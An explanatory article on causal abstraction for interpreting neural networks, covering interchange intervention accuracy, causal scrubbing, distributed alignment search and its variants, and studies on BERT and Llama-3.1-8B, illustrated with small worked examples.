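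Let i be an intervention that sets all the units belonging to one or more variables. Translating these settings gives a matching intervention i* on the high-level model. If N_i stands for the values of all units after the intervention, H_i* for the values of all high-level variables, and τ for the translation of every value at once, then the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if

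τ(N_i) = H_i*

for every intervention i that has a translation. In other words, we can intervene in the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the high-level model, and we always end up with the same values. For example, setting u1 to 10 on the base input (3, 4, 5, 2) makes u1, u2 and y equal to 10, 7 and 17. Setting S1 to 10 gives S1, S2 and y the same three values.

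A simplified model can agree with a network on every ordinary input without being an abstraction of it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units are ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, and its output is half their sum. On (5, 2), this gives (3 + 0 + 7)/2 = 5. They replace the first two units with a single yes-or-no variable for whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The simplified model outputs x1 for yes and x2 for no, which is always right on ordinary inputs. But if we copy the first two units from (9, 1) while the network processes (5, 2), the network outputs (8 + 0 + 7)/2 = 7.5. The yes-or-no variable is "yes" on both inputs, so the simplified model still predicts 5. They present this model as an abstraction of the network, but it doesn't meet their own definition, because the first two units also hold the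 size of the difference.

A high-level model can merge values that have the same effect on the rest of the network. This is also why it can have far fewer connections than the network it describes. Suppose a location in the network holds the two numbers (x1 + x2, x3), and later layers use only the first. The location depends on x3, and a probe could recover x3 from it perfectly. But replacing its contents with those from another input changes the output only through x1 + x2. The high-level model can therefore have a variable for x1 + x2 with no arrow from x3, even though x3 affects that location in the network. In BERT, every position in a layer can depend on every position in the layer below, so a readable explanation has to leave out nearly all of these connections.

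### Interchange intervention accuracy

Testing every possible intervention on a real network is out of the question. Researchers instead use values that the network produces on actual inputs, and they usually compare only the final outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, u ← s) = H(b, S ← s)]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N(b, u ← s) is the network's output on b when the units u are set to the values they take on s, and H(b, S ← s) is the high-level model's output after the same swap. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA becomes ordinary accuracy.

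The adding network has 10,000 possible inputs, so there are 100 million pairs. Across all pairs, aligning u1 with x1 + x2 gives an IIA of 100%, and aligning it with x3 + x4 gives 4.8%. Ordinary accuracy is 100% for both hypotheses because they predict the same totals.

An IIA of 100% does not guarantee a constructive abstraction. Suppose the high-level variable is the pair (x1, x2) instead of its sum, and the high-level model adds the pair's entries later. Every swap of u1 still gives the predicted output. But u1 is 7 for both (3, 4) and (4, 3), so no function can recover the pair from u1. This failure does not affect IIA, which never compares the intermediate values. IIA can also produce other false positives.

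A researcher who can train the network can also use the swaps as training examples. The Stanford AI Lab post describes this method, interchange intervention training, for a network that adds three numbers. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing the base's sum of the first two numbers with the source's should give 9 + 5 = 14. If the network gives another answer, gradient descent adjusts its weights. This produces a network with a known structure, but it doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained.

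### Which swaps are informative

Many swaps can succeed even when the claim being tested is false. Suppose someone claims that the third unit of the adding network, which has only zero weights, stores x1 + x2. With (3, 4, 5, 2) as the base and (4, 3, 0, 0) as the source, x1 + x2 is 7 on both, so the high-level model predicts that the output will remain 14. It does, because copying this unit never changes the output. Over all 100 million pairs, such matches give the unit an IIA of 6.7%.

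The problem is much worse when a network has only a few possible answers. If the adding network output only whether the total was at least 18, about 67% of swaps of x1 + x2 would leave the correct answer unchanged. The useless unit would then have an IIA of 67%, which researchers could easily mistake for partial success.

Geiger and colleagues therefore call a pair impactful if the swap changes the high-level model's output. The useless unit scores 0% on these pairs, because swapping it leaves the network's answer unchanged. The other pairs can reveal that a place carries more information than hypothesized, but they cannot distinguish the right place from one that has no effect on the output.

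### Swapping several variables at once

Swapping one part at a time can give misleading results when parts are redundant, as can activation patching. Suppose three units each record whether a number x is greater than 5, and the network outputs the majority value. On x = 7, all three units record "yes". If we replace one unit's value with its value on x = 2, the other two still record "yes", so the output is still "yes". Swapping a single unit never changes the output, so single swaps can't distinguish the hypothesis that the network takes a majority of the units from the hypothesis that the units have no effect and the output comes directly from x.

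Copying two units from x = 2 changes the output to no, which only the voting hypothesis predicts. If the high-level model has just one variable for "x is greater than 5", the researcher can also align that variable with all three units, since the definition allows a variable to correspond to a set of units. Swapping all three then has the effect that the high-level model predicts.

Taking the values from different source inputs often helps. In the adding network, copying u1 and u2 from the same source only reproduces the source's output. If we instead copy u1 from (1, 1, 6, 3) and u2 from (0, 0, 9, 9), the correct hypothesis predicts 2 + 18 = 20, which matches the network's output, while the rival predicts 9 + 0 = 9.

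The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of inputs and the number of variables swapped. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a task where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Its natural high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so each variable has 81² = 6,561 single swaps, and swapping both variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. For larger tasks, researchers have to test a sample.

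### The 2021 experiment on sentence pairs

Geiger and colleagues first applied the full procedure to natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Their examples came from an artificial dataset called Multiply Quantified NLI, whose sentences follow a fixed template with two quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" or "no") and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. For instance, "Every silly professor sells not every book" is neutral towards "Every silly professor sells not every chair".

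A tree-structured program computes the correct answers. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and continues up the tree until it has the relation between the whole sentences. For example, the object noun phrase "warm bread" is more specific than "bread", which helps determine that "every baker eats some warm bread" entails "every baker eats some bread". The high-level models came from this same program.

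The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 500,000 examples and trained from random weights a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions. They used the hardest available data split, in which the training set contains only the minimum a simple symbolic model would need to solve the rest.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.99% | 88.5% |
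| BiLSTM | 99.4% | 46.3% |
| Earlier network with the tree built into its design | 99.7% | 80.2% |

BERT outperformed a network designed for this task, so the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned something like the tree. The BiLSTM was a useful comparison because it had learned its training examples almost perfectly but generalised badly.

To keep testing manageable, they examined one intermediate variable at a time. For the relation between the object noun phrases, the high-level model calculated the relation from the phrases' words, then combined it with all the other words to get the answer. Suppose the base is the example about warm bread, and the source is a pair in which the object becomes more specific, such as "every professor sells some book" and "every professor sells some old book". Swapping the source's relation into the base reverses the base's relation and changes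 the high-level answer from entailment to neutral. If a place in BERT stores this relation, copying its value from the source to the base should also change BERT's answer to neutral.

There were too many possible places to test them all, so for each variable the researchers tried only the vectors above the relevant words and the special marker tokens, in 11 of BERT's 12 layers. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried every ordered pair, which meant a million swaps per place. Each combination of variable and layer took an average of 1.15 hours, so the 154 combinations took about 177 hours of computing.

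The researchers did not expect a perfect match, so they measured the largest subset of examples on which the high-level model held exactly. Two examples are consistent if the swap works with either one as the base and the other as the source. The researchers connected every consistent pair and looked for the largest clique, a group in which every example is connected to every other. The clique had to include at least one pair where the swap should change the answer. This requirement rules out places in the network where swaps have no effect, but most swaps in a large clique might still be uninformative, since one such pair is enough.

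For almost all the variables, the subsets were substantial for BERT but much smaller for the BiLSTM. The best location for the relation between the object noun phrases was in layer 4, at the position of the adjective in the premise's object. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, for the examples in the subset, BERT combines at this location the four words of the two noun phrases into a representation of their relation, and later combines that representation with the rest of the sentences.

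This is good evidence that BERT uses the relation between the object noun phrases, but weaker evidence for the tree. Each high-level model had only one variable between the words and the answer, so the swaps tested whether BERT uses individual phrase relations, but not whether it computes the larger relations from the smaller ones. Showing that would require a high-level model with several of these variables, and swaps that change more than one of them. The best places and subsets also came from a search, which makes a partial fit harder to interpret.

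The probes, trained on 12,800 examples, found the relation between the noun phrases at many more places than the swaps did. The two methods' results matched more closely for single nouns, verbs and adjectives. For quantifiers and negation, control probes trained on random labels did almost as well as the real ones, because there are so few such words that a probe can memorise them.

Integrated gradients identified much the same locations as the swaps, but the scores did not show that those locations encoded the relation between two phrases. The researchers reported scores only for the first layer, because in later layers importance tends to shift to the marker token that the classifier uses to produce its answer.

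The training also gave BERT considerable help. For every pair of sentences, BERT saw 11 pairs of smaller units, such as matching phrases, each labelled with the correct relation, so it had been taught the values of the variables the researchers later looked for. Without these examples, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%, about the same as the 54.0% of a simple model that ignores word order. The experiment therefore doesn't show that BERT would discover the structure from whole sentences alone. However, the BiLSTM received the same extra examples and still failed, so the labels alone were not enough.

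### Other methods as causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later argued that causal abstraction can serve as a common theory for most methods that explain networks. They express each method as a comparison between the network and a high-level model, which may be very small:

| Method | High-level model |
|---|---|
| Testing or scoring inputs by their effect on the output | input → output |
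| Activation patching, used to measure an indirect effect | input → component → output, and possibly input → output |
| Removing components, or testing a circuit | input → output ← on/off switch |
| Interchange interventions on named variables | any model that a researcher proposes |

Activation patching is the part of an interchange intervention performed on the network. In the adding network, replacing the base input with the source input changes the output by 11 − 14 = −3, which is the total effect. Copying only u1 from the source run changes it by 9 − 14 = −5, the indirect effect through u1. If we process the source input but hold u1 at its base value, the output is 16, so the direct effect that bypasses u1 is 16 − 14 = +2. We can calculate all three effects without knowing what u1 stores, and we need a hypothesis about its contents only to predict them in advance.

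For a circuit, the high-level model has a switch that disconnects everything outside the circuit. In this model, turning the switch on leaves the behaviour unchanged on the relevant inputs. A faithful circuit meets this condition, so it counts as a causal abstraction. But the high-level model has no variable for the information any component carries, so a faithfulness test doesn't establish what the components represent. The theory makes this limit precise, which is probably more useful than letting us call both circuits and detailed algorithms causal abstractions.

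Integrated gradients can also calculate the result of a swap, because its scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. We can use the hidden values from the source input as the baseline instead of zero. On the base input, u1 is 7 and its baseline is 2, so its score is 5. Subtracting 5 from the original output of 14 gives 9, the same result as swapping u1. The score of u2 is 7 − 9 = −2, so the two units no longer have equal scores, as they did with an all-zero baseline. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that this is an inefficient way to calculate a swap, which requires only one additional run once the source values are available.

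The theory also covers representations that mix several variables across the same units. A researcher can first re-express such a representation in new coordinates and then swap some of those coordinates. This makes it possible to learn an alignment instead of guessing one.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests an explanation with a high-level model and an alignment. However, it makes swaps only in the network, and only swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right.

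The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each part that is important under the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which the corresponding high-level variable has the same value, and uses the part's value on that input. For parts that the hypothesis leaves out, it uses values from any random input. It then repeats this for the parts that feed into the important ones, until it reaches the inputs.

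One hypothesis is that u1 stores x1 + x2 and u2 stores x3 + x4. To test this on the input (3, 4, 5, 2), the algorithm might take u1 from (6, 1, 0, 8) and u2 from (2, 2, 4, 3). Both units are still 7, so the output is still 14. Under the rival hypothesis, the algorithm can take u1 from any input where x3 + x4 is 7, such as (1, 1, 4, 3). That input gives u1 a value of 2, so the output falls to 9 if u2 stays at 7.

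Calling a component unimportant means claiming that it carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work without it. Redwood Research therefore replaced the component's value with one from a random input instead of with zero or an average. This removes the information about the current input but still gives the component a value that it normally takes.

The researchers applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They proposed that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and that a third head checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing the third head's output with its output on other sequences that give the same result for that check.

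Causal scrubbing cannot show how a network combines two representations, because it never intervenes on the high-level model and uses that model's variables only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. If someone claimed that the adding network multiplies x1 + x2 by x3 + x4, causal scrubbing would make the same replacements as for addition, and the output would remain 14. Redwood Research acknowledges that interchangeability is a weaker claim than the full hypothesis and that some incorrect hypotheses will pass.

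A hypothesis can also pass because it treats too little information as irrelevant. Suppose the hypothesis is that u1 and u2 each store the entire input, and that the network sums the four numbers in each copy and averages the totals. The algorithm can then replace a unit's value only with its value on an identical input, so nothing changes. An interchange intervention refutes it. If we copy u1 from (1, 1, 6, 3), the hypothesis predicts (11 + 14)/2 = 12.5, but the network outputs 9. Redwood Research addresses this problem by starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific, checking each time whether the behaviour survives.

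The choice of measure matters too, because causal scrubbing compares averages over a dataset. If the four inputs vary evenly from 0 to 9, the adding network's average output is 18. Scrubbing under the rival hypothesis makes most individual outputs wrong, but the errors cancel and the average stays at 18. The average squared error, however, rises from 0 to 66. IIA compares outputs one pair at a time, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

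Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary swaps in another respect, because it treats every path from input to output separately. If two later components read the same earlier component, each can receive a value from a different input. This can expose mistakes that stay hidden when both must receive the same value. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, so computing a single scrubbed output can take a very long time.

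## Finding where a variable is stored

An interchange intervention can only test an alignment that somebody has proposed, and good proposals are hard to find. Geiger and colleagues' search through BERT was slow even though they tried only whole vectors above a few words. A variable may also occupy just part of a vector. Each vector in the residual stream of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so there are 2^4096 subsets of entries to try.

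*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first hypothesize an algorithm and then search the network for its variables. Even an exhaustive search over neurons can fail, since the variable may not be stored in any subset of them.

### When every neuron mixes two variables

Suppose a network reads two numbers, a and b, and has two hidden neurons:

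h = (a + b, a − b)

The output is 2h₁ + h₂, which equals 3a + b. Our high-level model has one variable for a and another for b. On the base input, a = 1 and b = 2, so h is (3, −1) and the output is 5. On the source input, a = 5 and b = 0, so h is (5, 5) and the output is 15. Replacing only the base input's a with the source input's a should produce the hidden vector for a = 5 and b = 2, which is (7, 3).

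| What we copy from the source | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron | (5, −1) | 9 |
| second neuron | (3, 5) | 11 |
| both neurons | (5, 5) | 15 |
| a alone (the swap we want) | (7, 3) | 17 |

No swap of neurons produces (7, 3). Each neuron depends on both variables, so copying one neuron changes both variables. For example, the result can be (5, −1), which is the vector for a = 2 and b = 3. Someone who only swapped neurons might conclude that the network doesn't store a, although the two neurons always add up to 2a.

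The swap becomes easy if we rotate the vector by 45 degrees first. The new coordinates are

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2 · a

y₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2 = −√2 · b

The base vector is now (1.41, −2.83) and the source vector is (7.07, 0). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (7.07, −2.83), and rotating this back gives (7, 3).

### Distributed alignment search

We found this rotation by reading the network's formulas, which is impossible for a large trained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation instead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

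1. Choose a site, such as the residual stream at one token and layer, and a number k of coordinates for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the site's vector in each run.
3. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them without changing their lengths.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
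5. Rotate the result back and let the network calculate its output from there.
6. Make the same swap in the high-level model, and use gradient descent to adjust R so that the network's output moves closer to the high-level model's output. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA on pairs that were not in the training set.

Researchers usually repeat the procedure for several sites and values of k. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own coordinates, and the remaining coordinates keep their base values.

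Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula. If the columns of a matrix D are the k directions that belong to the variable, then

h_new = h_base + D·Dᵀ·(h_source − h_base)

In the example, D is the single direction (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (2, 6), and the part of this difference along D is (4, 4). Adding that part to the base gives (3, −1) + (4, 4) = (7, 3).

Training needs many pairs because a wrong direction can give the right output on one of them. For this pair, the wrong direction (0.6, 0.8) also gives 17. But with a = 1 and b = 7 as the source, a is the same on both inputs, so the output should stay at 5. Swapping along (0.6, 0.8) lowers it to 3.

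DAS assumes that each variable is stored in a linear subspace, meaning along a fixed set of directions. Because R is a rotation, the subspaces for different variables must also be at right angles, which rules out some linear encodings. For example, if h were (a, a + b), changing a alone would move the vector along (1, 1), but the vector's position along that direction would also depend on b, so no rotation could separate the two variables. If a vector's length stored one variable and its direction another, researchers would need a non-linear alignment map.

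Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on networks trained to compare two pairs of objects, again with one high-level variable per pair for whether its objects match. In the first hidden layer, DAS aligned both variables with an IIA of up to 1.00, while a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance. In the third layer, DAS scored only about 0.50, presumably because the network had already combined the two variables into an answer. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs, so they measure how well a rotation can fit those pairs more than how well it generalises.

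### A relation or only its ingredients

Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not show whether the network has composed anything at the site. A subspace might hold a relation between two words, or the two words separately for later layers to compare, and swapping the whole subspace has the same effect in both cases.

To tell these cases apart, Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched inside the subspace they had found. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to isolate a single component, such as the identity of the first object. In the networks that compare pairs, this gave an IIA of about 0.51, no better than chance. The networks had evidently computed whether the objects matched, and the subspace no longer encoded the objects' identities.

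The result for BERT was different. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in one word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". In layer 9, DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. A second search found that part of this subspace stored the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98, so the subspace held the two words rather than their relation. The second search is needed to find where a network combines two things, because the first alone would have placed the comparison too early.

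### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS finds the directions, but the researcher still has to choose how many. For a vector with 1,024 entries, a full search would require 1,024 separate training runs at every site. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns where each variable's coordinates begin and end. If a variable's coordinates run from boundary b₁ to boundary b₂, coordinate number i receives the weight

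m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The swap then takes a share m_i of coordinate i from the source and the rest from the base. Since the weights change smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can adjust the boundaries together with the rotation. The number β starts large and shrinks during training, which turns the partial swaps into complete ones. With boundaries at 0 and 3.5, for example, the third and fourth coordinates have weights of 0.59 and 0.37 when β is 1, and of 0.99 and 0.01 when β is 0.1.

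The method made it practical to apply DAS to what was then a large language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Wu and colleagues asked it to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered 85% of the questions correctly. They compared four high-level models, all of which give the right answer every time:

| Variables in the high-level model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
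|---|---|---|
| whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the two limits as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The results favour the two models that check limits. The first model's higher score is no reason to prefer it to the second. The first model is a weaker hypothesis because it doesn't specify how Alpaca handles the upper limit, and aligning one variable is easier than aligning two.

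The alignment also held for questions that weren't used to find it. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. On an untrained copy of the network, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 at some tokens, but this fell to 0 on the same kinds of check. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the vector.

### Neurons, principal components and features

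Other methods keep the swap but choose the coordinates differently. One method trains a mask that selects which neurons to swap. A mask has far fewer parameters than a rotation, and it gives a list of individual neurons that researchers can study further. However, it would fail on the two-neuron example because no selection of those neurons isolates a.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It doesn't use the high-level model, so the directions themselves can't be fitted to the answer the researcher hopes to find. A mask then selects which components to swap. The weakness is that a variable may strongly affect the output but account for little of the variation.

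Features from a sparse autoencoder are a third choice of coordinates. Researchers can often label them from the texts that activate them, and can use one trained autoencoder for many variables. But the autoencoder learns to reconstruct vectors, so a researcher's variable may not match a small group of features.

### Matching effects instead of training rotations

DAS takes a lot of compute when nobody knows which layer to search, because each layer needs its own training runs. To narrow the search, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) swaps each high-level variable over a set of input pairs, records how the output changes, and does the same for each candidate site in the network. If a site holds a variable, swapping either one should produce the same pattern of changes.

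For the adding network, with (3, 4, 5, 2) as the base and (1, 1, 6, 3) as the source, swapping the variable for x1 + x2 changes the output by −5, and swapping the variable for x3 + x4 changes it by +2. Swapping u1, u2 and the third unit changes the network's output by −5, +2 and 0, respectively. The first variable therefore matches u1, and the second matches u2.

With many variables and sites, the matches are less clean, so PLOT uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, measured here by the squared distance between two patterns of effects. This produces a table of weights linking variables to sites. Standard optimal transport would give each of the three units in the adding network, including the useless one, a third of the total weight. For large searches, Chang and colleagues therefore use a version that lets irrelevant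 sites receive almost no weight. They keep the sites with the largest weights and use a separate set of pairs to decide how many to swap and how strongly.

On the task with two pairs of objects, PLOT reached an average IIA of 0.993 in 4 seconds, while DAS reached 0.997 in 184 seconds. PLOT swapped ordinary neurons without any rotation, so the 0.60 that Geiger, Wu and colleagues reported for neurons may be low because of their search method. Their search considered only neighbouring neurons, whereas PLOT can combine any of them. The two studies trained separate networks, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

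PLOT can also work in stages, first choosing a layer and then searching within it, and DAS can be used for the second stage. In a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers, this combination located the carried digits with an IIA of 0.991, the same as a full DAS search, in 15 seconds instead of 55.

The largest test used Google's Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The high-level model first finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position.

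| Method | IIA for position | IIA for letter | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | 0.788 | 0.661 | 14 |
| Mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 15 |
| Mask over sparse-autoencoder features | 0.713 | 0.799 | 15 |
| PLOT with principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 68 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 0.881 | 0.869 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 510 |

Using PLOT to choose the layer made DAS about 20 times faster but lowered average accuracy by about two points. There is less reason to use PLOT alone here, because a mask over principal components did about as well in less than a quarter of the time. The letter seems to lie along a few major directions of variation, while a learned rotation helps find the position.

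### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) uses DAS to find out how Llama-3.1-8B combines two pieces of information. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary addition problems.

Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points around a circle, so Llama might start at August and move six steps around it. This is modular addition, in which the count starts again after 12. Alternatively, Llama might treat August as 8, calculate 6 + 8 = 14, and then convert 14 to February. Both procedures always give the same answer, so the answers alone can't show which one Llama uses.

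Llama was right every time when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count passed December. If the model counted months on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

To find where Llama combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues began with a high-level model of three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. They copied whole vectors between prompts, which indicated that the calculation happens at the last token of the prompt. They then trained DAS there at every layer, before and after the MLP block. For each task, they used 3,584 prompt pairs for training and 512 for testing, all from questions that Llama answered correctly.

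Suppose the base prompt asks for two months after April, and the source prompt asks for six months after October. Swapping the starting month should produce December, two months after October. Swapping the number should produce October, six months after April. The IIA values at layer 18 were:

| Variable and site | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (or first number), before the MLP block | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
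| Number to add, before the MLP block | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
| Result, after the MLP block | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

These subspaces had at most 16 of the 4,096 dimensions. After the MLP block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the result could now be swapped. This is strong evidence that the MLP block in layer 18 combines the two inputs. The two numbers in an addition problem were harder to separate, perhaps because Llama has already begun to mix them by that point. The researchers chose the size of each subspace by its score on the test pairs, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

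Finding the three variables doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because both a circle and an ordinary sum would combine a starting month and a number into a result. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped the result between different tasks. If Llama calculates 14 on the way to February, copying the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make it answer "February". This worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own, and at least 40% of the time for each of the three kinds of cyclic question.

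Swaps in the other direction are more decisive. When the researchers copied the result from a question about months into an addition problem, Llama output different numbers for three and fifteen, though both lead to March. A model that counted around a circle of 12 would represent them identically. Llama output the expected sum, or that sum plus exactly 100, in over 60% of swaps, and the swap never made a month's name more likely. Even for questions about months that Llama had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it output the correct sum in 63% of swaps. It had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert 30 into a month.

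These results support ordinary addition over modular addition for months, but they don't account for every prompt. Some swaps failed, so the model may also use another mechanism.

### How the neurons add

Feucht and colleagues also found Fourier features in Llama's representation of the sum. These features place a number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × n/T, where T is the period. With a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share one position, so the feature records only the last digit. With a period of 2, it records whether the number is odd or even.

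The periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for questions about months, where 12 would be the natural period. The researchers therefore call the mechanism base-10 addition. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which probably explains the answers that were too large by 100.

To test whether these features matter, the researchers located them with probes trained only on addition problems, then changed the positions during questions about cyclic concepts. On average, Llama's answers moved to the intended month, weekday or hour. But this required making the features ten times as strong as usual, and it largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". The features probably carry only part of the information that later layers use.

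Feucht and colleagues used the subspaces from DAS to find the neurons that do the adding. They searched layer 18 for neurons whose output direction overlaps with the subspace for the result of an addition. In 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP block, the overlap was above 0.4, where 1 would mean that a neuron writes only into the subspace. Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, and on months from 81% to 37% for additions of up to twelve months. Keeping them and setting all the others in the block to zero gave an accuracy of 86% on addition and 78% on months.

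The neurons form groups, one for each period. When Llama calculates four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the period-10 group add up to a vector that points to the position of 2, the last digit of 22. The output of the period-2 group points to "even". When the researchers disabled the two neurons in the period-2 group, Llama became more likely to miss by one hour, which gives an odd answer when the right one is even.

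Each neuron in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them through a non-linear function. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons took the starting hour mainly from one sum and the number of hours to add mainly from the other. The researchers suggest that multiplication helps the model combine the two. Trigonometry makes this plausible, since adding two angles involves products:

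cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The account is less complete for weekdays. When the researchers copied results from weekday questions into addition problems, the answers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. They have no good explanation for this shift, but they used it to predict the results of swaps in the other direction. Those swaps are weaker evidence than the month swaps because the researchers adjusted the prediction after seeing related results. The study covers one model and doesn't explain how the later layers turn 14 into February.

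## Judging whether a causal abstraction result can be trusted

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is good evidence for a high-level model only if a wrong model would have scored lower. Feucht and colleagues could show this for Llama because ordinary and modular addition predict different results when one copies a value from one task to another. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether a wrong model would have scored lower, and wrong models can score well for several reasons.

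### Alignment maps that are too powerful

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation as its alignment map, although the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. A non-linear map can separate variables that no rotation can, but it can also do part of the calculation that the researcher then credits to the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. A circuit receives two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. It has two internal variables:

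D1 = whether the first pair matches

D2 = the final answer

The output copies D2 and ignores D1. The circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can define one, B2, which is "yes" if D1 and D2 are equal. The description using D1 and B2 is invertible, because together they determine D2.

Suppose that on the base input the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Then D1 is "yes", D2 is "no" and B2 is "no". If we keep B2 and take D1 from a source input where the first pair doesn't match, D1 and B2 are both "no", so translating back makes D2 "yes". The output changes to "yes", as we would expect from a model that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. But changing D1 in the circuit itself has no effect on the output, which changed here only because the translation changed D2.

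Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen with almost any network. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different hidden vectors.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden vector that leads to it.
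4. The network is large enough to give every high-level variable a place, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every high-level model that gives the right answers has an alignment map that makes all its interchange interventions succeed. The map can work like a lookup table. The second condition ensures that a hidden vector identifies the input it came from. The third ensures that for any answer the high-level model predicts after a swap, some hidden vector produces it. The map can then send the swapped coordinates to that vector.

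The adding network doesn't meet the second condition. The inputs (3, 4, 5, 2) and (4, 3, 5, 2) produce the same hidden vector, but x1 + x3 is 8 for the first and 9 for the second, so no map can make the network look as if it adds x1 to x3 first. In large language models, the second condition doesn't rule out such misleading maps. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet it, if one ignores rounding.

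They then trained alignment maps to see whether gradient descent can find maps that make wrong descriptions fit. The non-linear maps were reversible networks, whose layers can be undone exactly. They first tested a three-layer network on the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA fell in the third layer, as it had for Geiger, Wu and colleagues. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the drop alone doesn't show that the network had already merged the two comparisons. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% IIA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

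The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task about John and Mary. Their high-level model had one variable, for whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn this task, but non-linear maps aligned the smaller ones with the high-level model too. With random weights, IIA was 100% at every size. These untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the alignment map must have learned the task itself.

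The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn some of the task.

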